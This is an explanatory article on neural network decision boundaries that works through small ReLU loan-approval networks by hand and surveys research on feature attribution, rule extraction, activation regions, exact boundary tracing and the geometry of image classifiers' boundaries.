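# Decision boundaries and the explanation of neural network processing: what feature attribution and rule extraction reveal

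## What are a decision boundary, a network's processing and the role of an input feature?

A classifier is a function that takes a list of measurements, called input features, and returns one answer from a fixed set. For example, it might take an applicant's income and debt and return "approve" or "refuse". A neural network classifier computes its answer from the features through layers of simple arithmetic. The numerical settings of this arithmetic, called weights, are adjusted on examples by a training procedure. Every such network divides its possible inputs into decision regions, one for each answer, and the decision boundary is where the regions meet.

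Researchers can draw the decision boundary of a network with two input features, but not one with thousands, so they rely on readable summaries. An attribution gives each input feature a score meant to express how much it contributed to an output. Rule extraction turns the network into if-then statements about the features. Researchers have built both kinds of summary since the 1990s. How easy these summaries are to read is separate from how much they reveal about the boundary.

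### A loan network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a lender's network has two input features, yearly income from 0 to 10 and existing debt from 0 to 5, both in tens of thousands of dollars. The features have limits because a network can behave unpredictably far outside the range of its training examples. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) restricts inputs to finite intervals for the same reason.

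The middle layer has two units. Each is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and passes the result on if it is positive, and passes on zero otherwise:

- first unit = max(0, income − debt)
- second unit = max(0, debt − 2)

The output layer turns these into one raw score per class. Such a score is a logit:

- approve = first unit
- refuse = second unit + 1

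The network's answer is the class with the higher logit. For an applicant with income 4 and debt 3, both units output 1, so approval has a logit of 1, refusal has a logit of 2, and the lender refuses. The logit difference, approve minus refuse, is −1. The softmax, the last step, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one (here 27% for approval) without changing their order. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) proves that two classes have equal probabilities exactly when their logits are equal, because the softmax divides the exponential of every logit by the same total.

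The boundary between approval and refusal therefore lies where the logit difference is zero. When debt is at most 2, the second unit outputs zero and the boundary is the line income = debt + 1. When debt is above 2, both units contribute and the boundary is the line income = 2 × debt − 1. The boundary bends where these lines meet, at income 3 and debt 2. Up to $20,000 of debt, an applicant needs another $10,000 of income to offset each further $10,000 owed. Above $20,000, the applicant needs another $20,000 of income for each further $10,000 owed.

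With more than two classes, an input lies on the boundary between classes i and j when their logits are equal *and no other logit is higher*. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) and *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) both define the boundary this way, as a tie for the maximum. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) requires only that two scores be equal, which is too broad because it includes ties below the maximum. Suppose the lender adds a third answer, "send to a loan officer". An applicant who scores 1 for approval, 1 for refusal and 3 for the officer is on a tie but still goes to the officer, and a small change in income doesn't alter that decision.

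The gradient of the logit difference gives the rate at which the difference changes with each feature. At income 4 and debt 3 the gradient is (1, −2), so an extra unit of income raises the difference by 1 and an extra unit of debt lowers it by 2. The normal vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary, is also (1, −2) on this piece of the boundary. Its entries show how much each feature matters for crossing the boundary there. On the low-debt piece the normal vector is (1, −1). Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) argue in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that for a classifier with one flat boundary, the normal vector is the only vector that faithfully explains the classification. The loan network has two normal vectors, so anyone explaining a refusal has to choose between them.

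*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the logit margin, the gap between two logits at the output, from the margin, the distance from an input to the decision boundary in input space. For the refused applicant, the logit gap is 1, while the nearest boundary point (income 4.2, debt 2.6) is about 0.45 units away. Multiplying both logits by ten increases the gap to 10 and lowers the probability of approval from 27% to under 0.01%, but doesn't move the boundary.

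### Explaining the processing

A network's processing is everything it computes to get from the input features to an answer. The loan network's processing can be written in four lines. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) describes a much larger case: ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and carries out some 10 billion operations to classify one picture.

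Their survey divided explanations of deep networks by what they explain. An explanation of processing describes why a particular input leads to a particular output, and they compare it to tracing a program as it runs. An explanation of representation describes what information the network contains, which is more like describing a program's data structures. For the loan network, an explanation of processing might be that the applicant's debt beyond $20,000 counted twice, and an explanation of representation might be that the second unit stands for "debt above a safe level".

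Gilpin and colleagues' processing category includes proxy models (simple models, such as decision trees, that imitate the network), automatic rule extraction, and salience maps, which are attributions in picture form that highlight the parts of an input that matter most. Their representation category covers studies of what layers, single neurons and directions inside the network stand for. They put networks built to explain themselves in a separate category.

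The 2018 survey by Gilpin and colleagues classes both proxy models and rules derived from a network's weights as explanations of processing. This is a little odd for proxy models, since they can be fitted to a network's outputs without using its internal calculations. The survey acknowledges that explanations of this kind emulate the processing and may not represent the underlying decision process. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) instead separates behavioural interpretability, which studies pairs of inputs and outputs and treats the model as a black box, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines the activations and parameters. Under this division, a proxy fitted to outputs is behavioural, while a rule derived from the weights at least starts out as mechanistic.

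Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, divide the methods differently, into rule-extraction, attribution and intrinsic methods. Rule-extraction methods approximate the network's decision-making with rules that a person can read. Attribution methods change a component of the input or the network and measure how much the change matters. Intrinsic methods alter the network's design to make it easier to explain. Ras and colleagues consider rules the clearest kind of explanation because a rule is hard to interpret in more than one way. They say attributions show which input factors had a significant effect but not why those factors were important.

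They rank fidelity highest, meaning the degree to which an explanation agrees with the network's mapping from inputs to outputs. For a classifier, a natural measure is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer. The rule "approve if income exceeds debt by more than 1" agrees with the loan network on 91% of inputs, counted evenly over the permitted range. All of its errors are approvals that the network would refuse, and they lie in one wedge beside the boundary, where debt is above 2. The rule misses the bend in the boundary, which a reader could not tell from the 91% alone.

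Explanations can also be local, concerning one input or its neighbourhood, or global, covering the whole network. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, criticised Gilpin and colleagues for grouping linear proxies, which are local, with extracted rules, which are usually global. Zhang and colleagues prefer a scale that has, between local and global, semi-local explanations for groups of similar inputs.

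According to Ras and colleagues, local explanations are more faithful than global ones. That is plausible, but some of this advantage is easy to achieve because a small neighbourhood contains little of the decision boundary, and often none. For example, around an applicant with income 9 and debt 1, the explanation "always approve" has perfect fidelity but doesn't show where approval stops.

### The argument from regions to summaries

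The case for reading attributions and rules as a guide to the boundary has three steps:

1. Its decision regions fully describe a classifier's answers.
2. The processing fixes those regions.
3. Attributions and rules summarise the processing in a form that a person can read.

If all of this holds in a strong enough sense, a person who reads the summaries learns where the answers change.

The claim about regions is close to true by definition. Melnik and Pollack (1999) gave it a concrete form. They trained a network with 80 hidden units to tell points inside a circle from points outside it, computed the decision region exactly, and wrote that the region "fully describes what the network is doing". Their picture showed where the learned circle departs from a true one. It also showed stray regions at least 50 units from the origin, far from a circle of radius 1, where the network would misclassify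 points. (Strictly, the picture belongs to a simplified network: the trained units were smooth, and the algorithm treated them as on-off switches.)

A network's processing determines its decision regions, at least if the network has no randomness, because the same input and weights always produce the same answer. But different processing can produce the same regions, as the example of the multiplied logits showed.

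A summary of a network's processing leaves things out, and nothing in the argument guarantees that it preserves the decision boundary. Gilpin and colleagues describe a tension between interpretability and completeness, where a more complete explanation lets people anticipate the network's behaviour in more situations. Printing every operation and parameter would always give a perfectly complete explanation, but nobody could use it. Gilpin and colleagues also warn that the most readable descriptions often have no predictive power, and they consider it unethical to win users' trust with a simplified description whose limits those users cannot understand.

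### What the boundary tells and what it leaves out

Knowing the boundary tells us which changes flip an answer. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, call any input on the boundary a flip point and search for the one closest to a given input. For the refused applicant, the closest flip point has $2,000 more income and $4,000 less debt, and any step beyond it brings approval. Which point is closest depends on the units. If debt were recorded in units of $1,000, a different point would be closest, so Yousefzadeh and O'Leary insist on normalising and weighting the features sensibly before measuring distance.

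An input's closeness to the boundary can indicate whether the network has misclassified it. In their experiments, misclassified inputs tended to lie much closer to a flip point than correctly classified ones, while many of the mistakes had very high softmax scores. They also collect the directions from every input in a dataset to its closest flip point and extract the dominant ones to identify the features that most often flip answers.

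The regions also show which combinations of features a network treats alike. The loan network approves both an applicant with income 3 and no debt and one with income 9 and debt 4. In a less orderly case, Melnik and Pollack trained a network to predict the monthly direction of the S&P 500 share index and found 28 separate decision regions in the part of the input space that held the training data. The network was right on more than 80% of that data, but they judged that it would probably do badly on new data because its regions were so fragmented.

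A decision boundary does not determine the network's confidence, as measured by its softmax score. The distance to a flip point may be a better guide to correctness than that score, but it is a different quantity. The boundary also does not show why training produced the network it did. Panahi and colleagues study two classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, and prove that in the ideal case two common training objectives lead to the same boundary but different logits. The logit is most sensitive to the input at the boundary under squared error, but equally sensitive everywhere under cross-entropy, the usual objective for classifiers.

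The mechanism can differ even more radically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs a network with feedback loops and a chain without any that have the same output probabilities for every input at the chosen delay. No number of input-output trials can distinguish them, but recordings from a single interior unit do so with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Behaviour is still evidence about mechanism in ordinary cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defends using it to narrow down hypotheses, but grants that a model's success at an input-output function does not show how the model carries it out.

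### Three meanings of a feature's role

The role of debt can mean its effect on the score, on the answer for one applicant, or on the answer over all possible applicants.

For an applicant with income 10, the logit difference falls from 9 to 1 as debt rises from 0 to 5. Debt therefore has a large effect on this applicant's score, but it doesn't change the answer, which is approval throughout. Across all applicants, debt matters a good deal, because for any income between 1 and 9, some change in debt within the permitted range flips the answer. Changing income can flip the answer at every level of debt.

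The opposite mismatch also occurs. At income 1 and debt 1.5, both hidden units output zero, and small changes in either feature don't change the score. But raising income past 2.5 changes the refusal to an approval.

In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) illustrate the difference between a model's score and its decision with a small example. Three features A, B and C are each 0 or 1, the score is A + B + 10AC + 10BC, and the decision is "yes" when the score is at least 1. When all three features are 1, the score is 22. Shapley values, which average each feature's effect on the score over every order of adding the features, attribute 10 of this to C and 6 each to A and B. Although C has the largest attribution, changing it doesn't change the decision for any of the eight possible inputs. C adds to the score only when A or B is 1,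 and in those cases the score is already at least 1 without C.

Computing importance for the answer instead of the score would remove that error, but it would not answer all of a refused applicant's questions. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that if income and loan amount are the two most important features in a refusal, the applicant still cannot tell whether changing one of them would be enough to reverse the decision, or whether even changing both would fail.

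They add that a lender need not act on the class with the higher score. It may choose its own threshold by weighing the probabilities against costs and profits. Suppose the lender approves only when the softmax gives approval at least 80%. The working boundary then moves to where the logit difference is about 1.4, and the lender refuses the applicant with income 10 once debt passes roughly 4.8. Debt now has a role in that applicant's outcome, although none of the scores have changed.

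## How does the processing fix where the boundary lies?

A network's weights determine where its decision boundary lies, and in a ReLU network anyone with the weights can compute the boundary piece by piece. The boundary between two classes is flat in the last hidden layer. The earlier layers determine its shape in the space of input features, where it usually bends.

### Flat in the last layer, bent at the input

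The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the values from the last hidden layer, plus a constant. The difference between two logits is then also a weighted sum plus a constant, and the points where it equals zero form a hyperplane. This is a straight line if the last hidden layer has two units, a plane if it has three, and the flat equivalent in higher dimensions if it has more. A network with ten classes has 45 pairs and so up to 45 hyperplanes, but the decision boundary includes only the parts where the two tied logits are the highest.

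In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) measured how much the earlier layers can bend such a hyperplane. They gave deep networks random weights, placed a flat boundary in the final layer and computed the curvature of the matching boundary in input space. Some of this boundary's principal curvatures, which measure how it bends along each of a set of perpendicular directions, grew exponentially with the number of layers. This happened in what they call the chaotic phase, where the weights are large enough that two nearby inputs move apart as they pass through the layers.

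These networks were untrained, so the result concerns what depth makes possible. Poole and colleagues suggest using random networks as a null model for comparison with trained ones.

ReLU networks have corners instead of smooth curves, and *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) explains how the layers multiply them. A layer can send several parts of its input space to the same output, as if folding the space. For example, ReLU(x) is max(0, x), so ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, which is 3 when x is 3 or −3. If the next layer tests whether this value exceeds 3, its single threshold becomes two boundary points in the input, 3 and −3. Each further fold repeats what the later layers do in each part of the space that it maps together.

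Montúfar and colleagues also trained two networks on the same two-class problem, one with a single hidden layer of 20 units and the other with two hidden layers of 10 units each. The two-layer network's boundary had more straight pieces and followed the intended boundary more closely, but this was one illustration and not a systematic comparison.

### A second loan network

The geometry is easier to follow in a second lender's network, because each hidden unit receives only one input feature. The features are existing debt (x1, in tens of thousands of dollars) and missed payments (x2). Both range from 0 to 5, and the network accepts fractions, although actual counts of missed payments are whole numbers.

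- h1 = ReLU(x1 − 2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2)
- f = 4 − 3 × h1 − h2

Here f is the approve logit minus the refuse logit, and the lender approves an applicant when f is positive. The value of f starts at 4 and falls by 1 for each missed payment and by 3 for each $10,000 of debt above $20,000.

In terms of the hidden units, the boundary is the straight line 3 × h1 + h2 = 4. To express it in the input features, we have to take the two cases of the first unit separately:

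- For debt up to 2, h1 is zero and the boundary is x2 = 4.
- For debt above 2, h1 is x1 − 2 and the boundary is 3 × x1 + x2 = 10.

The two pieces meet at debt 2 and four missed payments. The boundary bends there because the first unit discards information. Every applicant with four missed payments and debt of at most 2 produces the same hidden values, h1 = 0 and h2 = 4. The whole flat piece of the boundary, from debt 0 to debt 2, therefore maps to a single point on the straight line in the hidden layer.

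Applicant P has debt 1 and one missed payment, and the lender approves P with f = 3. If P's debt stays the same, the decision changes at four missed payments, 3 units away. But the nearest boundary point is on the other piece, at debt 2.8 and 1.6 missed payments. Its distance from P is 6/√10, or about 1.90.

### The local linear map

The same case-by-case calculation works for a ReLU network of any size. Once we know which units are on for a given input, the rest of the calculation is linear arithmetic. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) writes this out for a network with two hidden layers.

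Let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be the weight matrices of the two hidden layers and the output layer, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ their constants. For an input x, the first layer computes W₁x + b₁ and then replaces negative entries with zero. Replacing an entry with zero is the same as multiplying it by zero, so the ReLU step amounts to multiplying by an on/off matrix D₁. This matrix has a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on, a 0 for each unit that is off, and zeros elsewhere. The second layer has its own on/off matrix, D₂. The logits are then:

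W₃ D₂ (W₂ D₁ (W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Multiplying out the brackets gives a linear map, logits = Ax + c, where:

- A = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁
- c = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ b₁ + W₃ D₂ b₂ + b₃

Each row of A holds the weights of the input features in one class's logit. Subtracting the row for "refuse" from the row for "approve" gives the gradient of the logit difference. Each additional layer adds a factor to the product, so the computation needed to find A grows in proportion to the number of layers.

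For the second loan network, W₁ leaves the two features as they are, b₁ is (−2, 0), and the output weights for f are (−3, −1) with constant 4. At P the first unit is off and the second is on. The on/off matrix removes the −3, so the gradient is (0, −1) and the local formula is f = 4 − x2. When both units are on, the gradient is (−3, −1), the constant becomes 4 + 6 = 10, and the local formula is f = 10 − 3 × x1 − x2.

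The on/off matrices depend on x, so each formula holds only while no unit switches. Inputs that share an on/off pattern form an activation region. For the permitted inputs, the second loan network has two activation regions, separated by the line where debt is 2. If P's debt rises to 4, the formula f = 4 − x2 still gives 3, but the network's actual value is −3 and the lender refuses.

Barua and colleagues report that their method exactly reproduced every individual prediction of their trained networks. This follows from the algebra, so it confirms that their program works but is little evidence of how useful the formulas are. They also propose using the formulas for exact what-if analysis, in which a developer changes a feature and calculates the new output. The calculation is exact only while the input stays within the same region. In a network with three hidden layers, trained to tell three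 species of iris apart, they found that half of the test flowers were within 0.109 of the nearest edge of their region, on features scaled to a standard deviation of one.

There are two reasons to read that figure with care. First, the article's formula divides a unit's weighted sum by the length of the unit's own weight vector, which gives a true input distance only in the first layer. Second, a switch is not a decision boundary, although the article calls it one. For P, the nearest switch is at distance 1, where debt reaches 2, and crossing it does not change the approval.

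### Where each piece of the boundary ends

Within one activation region the logit difference is linear, so the inputs where it equals zero, if there are any, form a flat piece. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) use this in *The Geometry of Deep Networks* to derive a formula for the whole boundary. For each region, they take the hyperplane where the logit difference is zero and keep only the part inside that region, then combine the parts.

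Only the part of the line inside the region where its formula applies belongs to the boundary. For example, the line 3 × x1 + x2 = 10 passes through the point with debt 1.7 and 4.9 missed payments, but that point isn't on the boundary. Debt is below 2 there, so the formula that produced the line doesn't apply, and f is −0.9.

A piece that reaches the edge of its region must continue in the neighbouring region, because the network's output has no jumps. It may continue in a different direction. Balestriero and colleagues give the angle between two neighbouring pieces in terms of their gradients, α and α′:

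cos(angle) = |α · α′| / (‖α‖ ‖α′‖)

For the gradients (0, −1) and (−3, −1), the cosine is 1/√10, so the boundary turns by about 72 degrees. In the income-and-debt network, the same formula gives a turn of about 18 degrees. The formula does not include the constants c, and multiplying a gradient by any positive number does not change the angle. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that measures of how strongly the output changes with the input cannot, by themselves, show how much the boundary bends.

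*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes how the region edges arise. Each unit switches between off and on at a surface. For a unit in the first layer, this surface is a hyperplane. For a unit in a later layer, it is flat within each region that the earlier layers create and can bend only where it meets the switching surface of an earlier unit. The logit difference acts like one more unit at the end of the network, so the decision boundary can also bend only where some hidden unit switches.

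Activation regions are always convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it, but decision regions need not be. For example, the second lender refuses an applicant with no debt and 4.5 missed payments, and another with a debt of 3.5 and no missed payments, but approves the applicant halfway between them.

Because of this geometry, the gradient at one input gives only limited information about the boundary. At P the gradient is (0, −1), which is perpendicular to the piece x2 = 4, but the nearest piece has the gradient (−3, −1). Wang and colleagues point out that the gradient can even be perpendicular to a line that isn't part of the boundary, because the local formula equals zero only outside the region where it holds.

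### How many regions a network can have, and how many it has

Within a convex region, a linear function is zero on at most one flat piece, unless it is zero everywhere in the region. The number of activation regions therefore limits how many pieces a two-class boundary can have. N hidden units have 2^N on/off patterns, so there are at most 2^N regions, or about 8 × 10²⁸ for 96 units.

Most of these patterns cannot occur if there are few input features. With one hidden layer and two input features, each unit's switching surface is a straight line. Montúfar and colleagues cite the classical result that n lines can form at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, so a single layer of 96 units gives at most 4,657.

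Depth greatly increases the possible number of regions. Montúfar and colleagues prove this with a network that folds its input space repeatedly. Suppose the 96 units form three layers of 32, with two input features. In the first layer, 16 units fold each feature 16 times, producing 16 × 16 = 256 copies of one square. The second layer does the same within every copy, giving 65,536 squares. The last layer can cut each square into 529 regions, so some choice of weights gives at least 34,668,544 regions.

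Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions such networks typically have. They proved that, for random weights and under certain conditions on the gradients and constants, the average number of regions per unit of volume has an upper limit that doesn't depend on depth. This limit grows as the number of units raised to the power of the number of input features. For 96 units and two features, their estimate is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, nearly the same as for a single layer.

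One explanation for the low number of regions comes from following a line through input space. A new region starts wherever a unit switches on or off. For the line to cross many regions, a typical unit would have to switch repeatedly, so its weighted sum would have to cross zero many times. That requires either very large gradients or carefully coordinated ones, which random weights rarely produce.

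Training could in principle produce the coordination, so Hanin and Rolnick tried to induce it by training networks with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task where more regions would help. The number of regions rose above 4,608, but only by a small factor. They also trained networks of the same size on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with some labels scrambled. Along lines through the input space, they found about 96 regions on average, as their theory predicts, and slightly more when more labels were scrambled.

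Montúfar and colleagues had argued that their folded networks are not isolated cases, because small changes to the weights preserve the number of regions. They also conceded that the probability of reaching such weights may be very small. The two results are compatible because networks with tens of millions of regions exist, even though ordinary training did not produce them in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments. Those experiments used small, fully connected networks, and their proof does not guarantee that its conditions still hold after training.

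"Surprisingly few" also applies only to inputs with few dimensions. When a network has fewer units than input features, Hanin and Rolnick's limit becomes 2^N again. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so for a 96-unit network on the full space of images, the limit doesn't rule out any activation patterns.

Barua and colleagues counted the regions that contained data. They trained a network with a single hidden layer of eight units on Spambase, a set of about 4,600 emails described by 57 features. The training emails occupied 195 of the 256 possible on/off patterns. In a network with three hidden layers and 28 units in total, they occupied 1,981 regions, or fewer than two emails per region on average. The test emails fell in 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training emails.

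A local formula in such a network is exact, but it describes how the network processes only one or two emails. In the image networks that Balestriero and colleagues examined, no region contained more than one image. A complete list of the formulas would fix the boundary everywhere but would hardly help a reader.

### Tracing the boundary exactly along lines and planes

Since the full set of regions is usually too large to list, some researchers compute the boundary exactly on a small part of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) does this for a line between two inputs. Its algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point on the line where the network's local formula changes.

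The algorithm follows the line through the network one layer at a time. A weighted sum turns a straight line into another straight line, so it adds no break points. A ReLU step adds a break point wherever a unit's value crosses zero. The algorithm then treats each resulting segment as a new line and passes it to the next layer.

On the line from P, with debt 1 and one missed payment, to an applicant with debt 5 and one missed payment, the first hidden unit switches at debt 2. This splits the line into two segments, and f is linear on each. The network gives f = 3 at debt 1, f = 3 at debt 2 and f = −6 at debt 5. So f stays at 3 on the first segment and falls steadily to −6 on the second, reaching zero a third of the way along, at debt 3. These three evaluations are enough to show that the line has no other crossings.

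In the worst case, the number of segments for a network of ReLU layers grows like the number of units per layer raised to the number of layers, which is on the order of 33,000 for three layers of 32 units. Hanin and Rolnick's average for networks of that shape is about 96, which helps explain why the method is fast in practice. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that it often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. The method requires a piecewise linear network, but it covers the usual layers of image classifiers, including convolution and max-pooling.

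Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to a neural network for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network either reports no conflict or advises one of four manoeuvres (*Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis*, 2020). They varied the distance of an approaching aircraft along a line in a head-on scenario and found a stretch where the network advises a strong left turn, inside a longer stretch where it advises a weak left turn. Evaluating the network at regularly spaced points had missed the strong left turn.

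Sotoudeh and Thakur repeated this for many lines and also found an area behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left can cause a weak left turn, towards the intruder. The sampled picture looked mostly symmetric and showed the aircraft turning away from danger. A finer grid would have revealed more, but they stress that nobody knows in advance how fine it has to be.

A related tool, *SyReNN* (2021), computes exact boundaries on two-dimensional slices. For ACAS Xu, each slice varies the intruder's position and holds its heading and the speeds of both aircraft fixed. DeepPoly, a method that computes approximate bounds on a network's possible outputs, had to divide a slice into 10,000 parts to approximate the boundaries effectively, and the result was still imprecise. SyReNN computed the exact boundaries in less time than DeepPoly needed for a mediocre approximation with 3,025 parts.

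The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepPoly because, as *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application to Understanding* (2019) explains, DeepPoly is meant to answer yes-or-no questions about small, high-dimensional regions, not to map large two-dimensional ones.

Exact tracing takes more computation as dimensions are added. If Hanin and Rolnick's estimate held for a network with 60,000 units, a line would cross about 60,000 regions and a plane about 1.8 billion. Their method for finding regions also works in three or more dimensions, but they note that it slows down as the number of regions grows.

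A slice can also miss the boundary point nearest to the input, which is the one that matters most. With missed payments fixed at 1, P meets the boundary at debt 3, a distance of 2. With debt fixed at 1, P meets it at 4 missed payments, a distance of 3. Both distances are exact, but the nearest boundary point is at distance 1.90 and lies on neither line. Finding the nearest point exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, which means that every known method can take a very long time in the worst cases. Wang and colleagues therefore run several search algorithms for a limited time and use the closest point found.

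### What access to the internals adds

Someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers can also find boundary points. Suppose they know that the second lender approves P and refuses the applicant with debt 5 and one missed payment. They submit the applicant halfway between these two, read the answer, and keep the half of the line between them whose ends have different answers. Ten such steps narrow the boundary crossing to a range of debt about $40 wide, around $30,000.

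This procedure must start from two inputs with different answers, and it finds one crossing between them. It would not have found the strong-left zone in the ACAS Xu network from points on either side, because the network gives both points the same advice. Querying more points along the line helps, but any finite set of points leaves gaps where another zone could lie.

Someone with access to the weights can remove that uncertainty on a chosen line or plane by computing where each local formula begins and ends, and therefore where the answer cannot change. They can also get the exact normal vector at a boundary point from a single calculation, whereas someone without access has to estimate it from several neighbouring boundary points. If the network has many input features, they still have to choose which lines and planes to examine.

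### One boundary, many mechanisms

The weights determine the boundary, but different weights can produce the same boundary. For example, doubling the output weights and the constant of the second loan network changes its scores but none of its decisions, as with multiplying the logits of the income-and-debt network.

The internal units can change without changing the score. We can replace h1 with two identical units, each computing ReLU(x1 − 2), and give each an output weight of −1.5. The new network has the same logit difference for every input. An explanation that assigns a role to each unit would now have two units for excess debt instead of one.

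A larger change to the processing can also preserve every decision. Suppose another lender replaces the first unit with one that combines both features:

- g1 = ReLU(6 × x1 + x2 − 16)
- f′ = 4 − g1 − h2

When g1 is off, the boundary is x2 = 4. When g1 is on, f′ equals 20 − 6 × x1 − 2 × x2, which is zero on the line 3 × x1 + x2 = 10. These are the same two pieces, meeting at the same corner. The two lenders give the same answer to every applicant, but this network has no unit that detects debt above $20,000.

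Their scores also respond differently to the features. Both lenders approve an applicant with debt 2.4 and one missed payment. For this applicant, the original network's gradient is (−3, −1), so a little more debt lowers the score. In the new network, g1 is off, so the gradient is (0, −1) and a little more debt doesn't change the score.

The two networks' gradients agree much more closely on the boundary. Both are (0, −1) along the piece x2 = 4. Along the other piece, one is (−3, −1) and the other is (−6, −2), which point in the same direction. The directions must match wherever the boundary is smooth and the gradients aren't zero, because each gradient is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards approval. The decisions determine the gradient's direction there but not its length, and they barely constrain the gradient away from the boundary.

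The boundary gives some information about the processing. A ReLU network's boundary can bend only where a hidden unit switches, so some hidden unit must switch at the corner at debt 2 and four missed payments. In the original network, that unit switches along the line x1 = 2, and in the new one, along 6 × x1 + x2 = 16. An outsider who knows every decision can locate the corner but cannot tell which of these lines runs through it.

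## What do the boundaries of trained networks look like?

Exact tracing shows the boundary only along chosen lines and planes. To learn its shape around a photograph with thousands of input features, researchers search outwards from the photograph for points where the network's classification changes, then measure how far away those points are and how the boundary curves there.

### Connected regions

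Each loan network has one unbroken region per answer. Melnik and Pollack's share-index network had 28 separate regions, and a large image classifier could in principle have far more.

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for disconnected pieces of decision regions in CaffeNet, a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. They took two inputs that the network classified the same way and tried to join them by a path that stayed inside the decision region. They first tried a nearly straight path. If that failed, they moved the midpoint into the region where necessary and repeated the procedure on each half.

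Fawzi and colleagues tried 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two photographs, a photograph and a slightly altered photograph of something else, and a photograph and altered random noise. The alterations made the network give both inputs the same answer. The program found a path every time, and they concluded that each class has a single connected region. The evidence falls slightly short of that conclusion, because the program checks each path only at sample points. Sampling can miss a narrow strip where the network gives a different answer, as it did in the aircraft network.

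The classification regions are connected but not convex. A random blend of two photographs from the same region stayed in the region about 80% of the time, while a blend of five or more usually left it. A rule that lists conditions such as "this feature is below that value" describes a convex box, so no single rule of this kind can match one of these regions exactly.

### Flat in most directions

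Fawzi and colleagues also studied the boundaries of two smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers. For each of 1,000 images, they found the nearest boundary point they could and measured the boundary's principal curvatures there. The boundary was almost flat in most directions, with curvatures close to zero, and clearly curved in a few.

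The boundary curved in many of the same directions near different images. Fawzi and colleagues extracted the most common of these directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary also curved strongly along them near images outside that set. The strongest of these directions were small, localised stripe patterns.

They then measured how much of the length of a change to an image lies within the 200 leading shared directions. For a random change, the share was 25%, as expected for 200 directions out of 3,072 (the square root of 200/3,072 is about 0.255). For the smallest change that flips the network's answer, it was 64% in one network and 60% in the other. For the difference between two ordinary images, it was about 10%.

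This helps explain how a classifier can withstand a good deal of random noise and still change its answer after a tiny, carefully chosen alteration. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example. The 200 directions account for 64% of a typical adversarial change by length but only 41% by squared length, so by the second measure more than half of the change lies outside them.

### Fifty directions to the boundary

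In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions lead from an image to a nearby boundary. Their program searches for the smallest change to the image that produces a wrong answer while keeping every pixel value within its valid range. It then searches for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, then at right angles to both, and so on.

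In the second loan network, the first direction for applicant P leads to the nearest boundary point, 1.90 units away on the line 3 × x1 + x2 = 10. The second direction, at right angles to the first, reaches the boundary at no debt and four missed payments, about 3.16 units away. If the boundary were just that line, the second direction would run parallel to it and never meet it, so P has a second direction only because the boundary bends.

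Paiton and colleagues applied the search to 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class. They limited the search to 50 directions per image because of the computation required, and it found all 50 for every image. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the training program alters images within a set limit to increase the network's error as much as it can, then trains the network on the altered images.

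The accuracies they report at each distance imply the following counts:

| Distance from the image | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

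*Number of images, out of 100, for which the search found the boundary within the given distance.*

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so a change of length 0.25, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, alters each by about one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. For 89 of the 100 images, there were at least ten perpendicular directions in which a change that small made a network with ordinary training give a wrong answer.

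Paiton and colleagues also tested 100 random directions between the axes of each subspace, which contains all combinations of the directions found so far. As they added dimensions, the average distance to the boundary rose smoothly but less than proportionally, with most of the increase in the first few dimensions. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much further away between the axes than along them.

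A random direction counted only if its boundary point was a valid image. At least 40% of the directions met this condition for the ordinarily trained network, and at least 60% did for the adversarially trained one. The boundary is therefore close in a large share of each subspace, but not necessarily in all of it.

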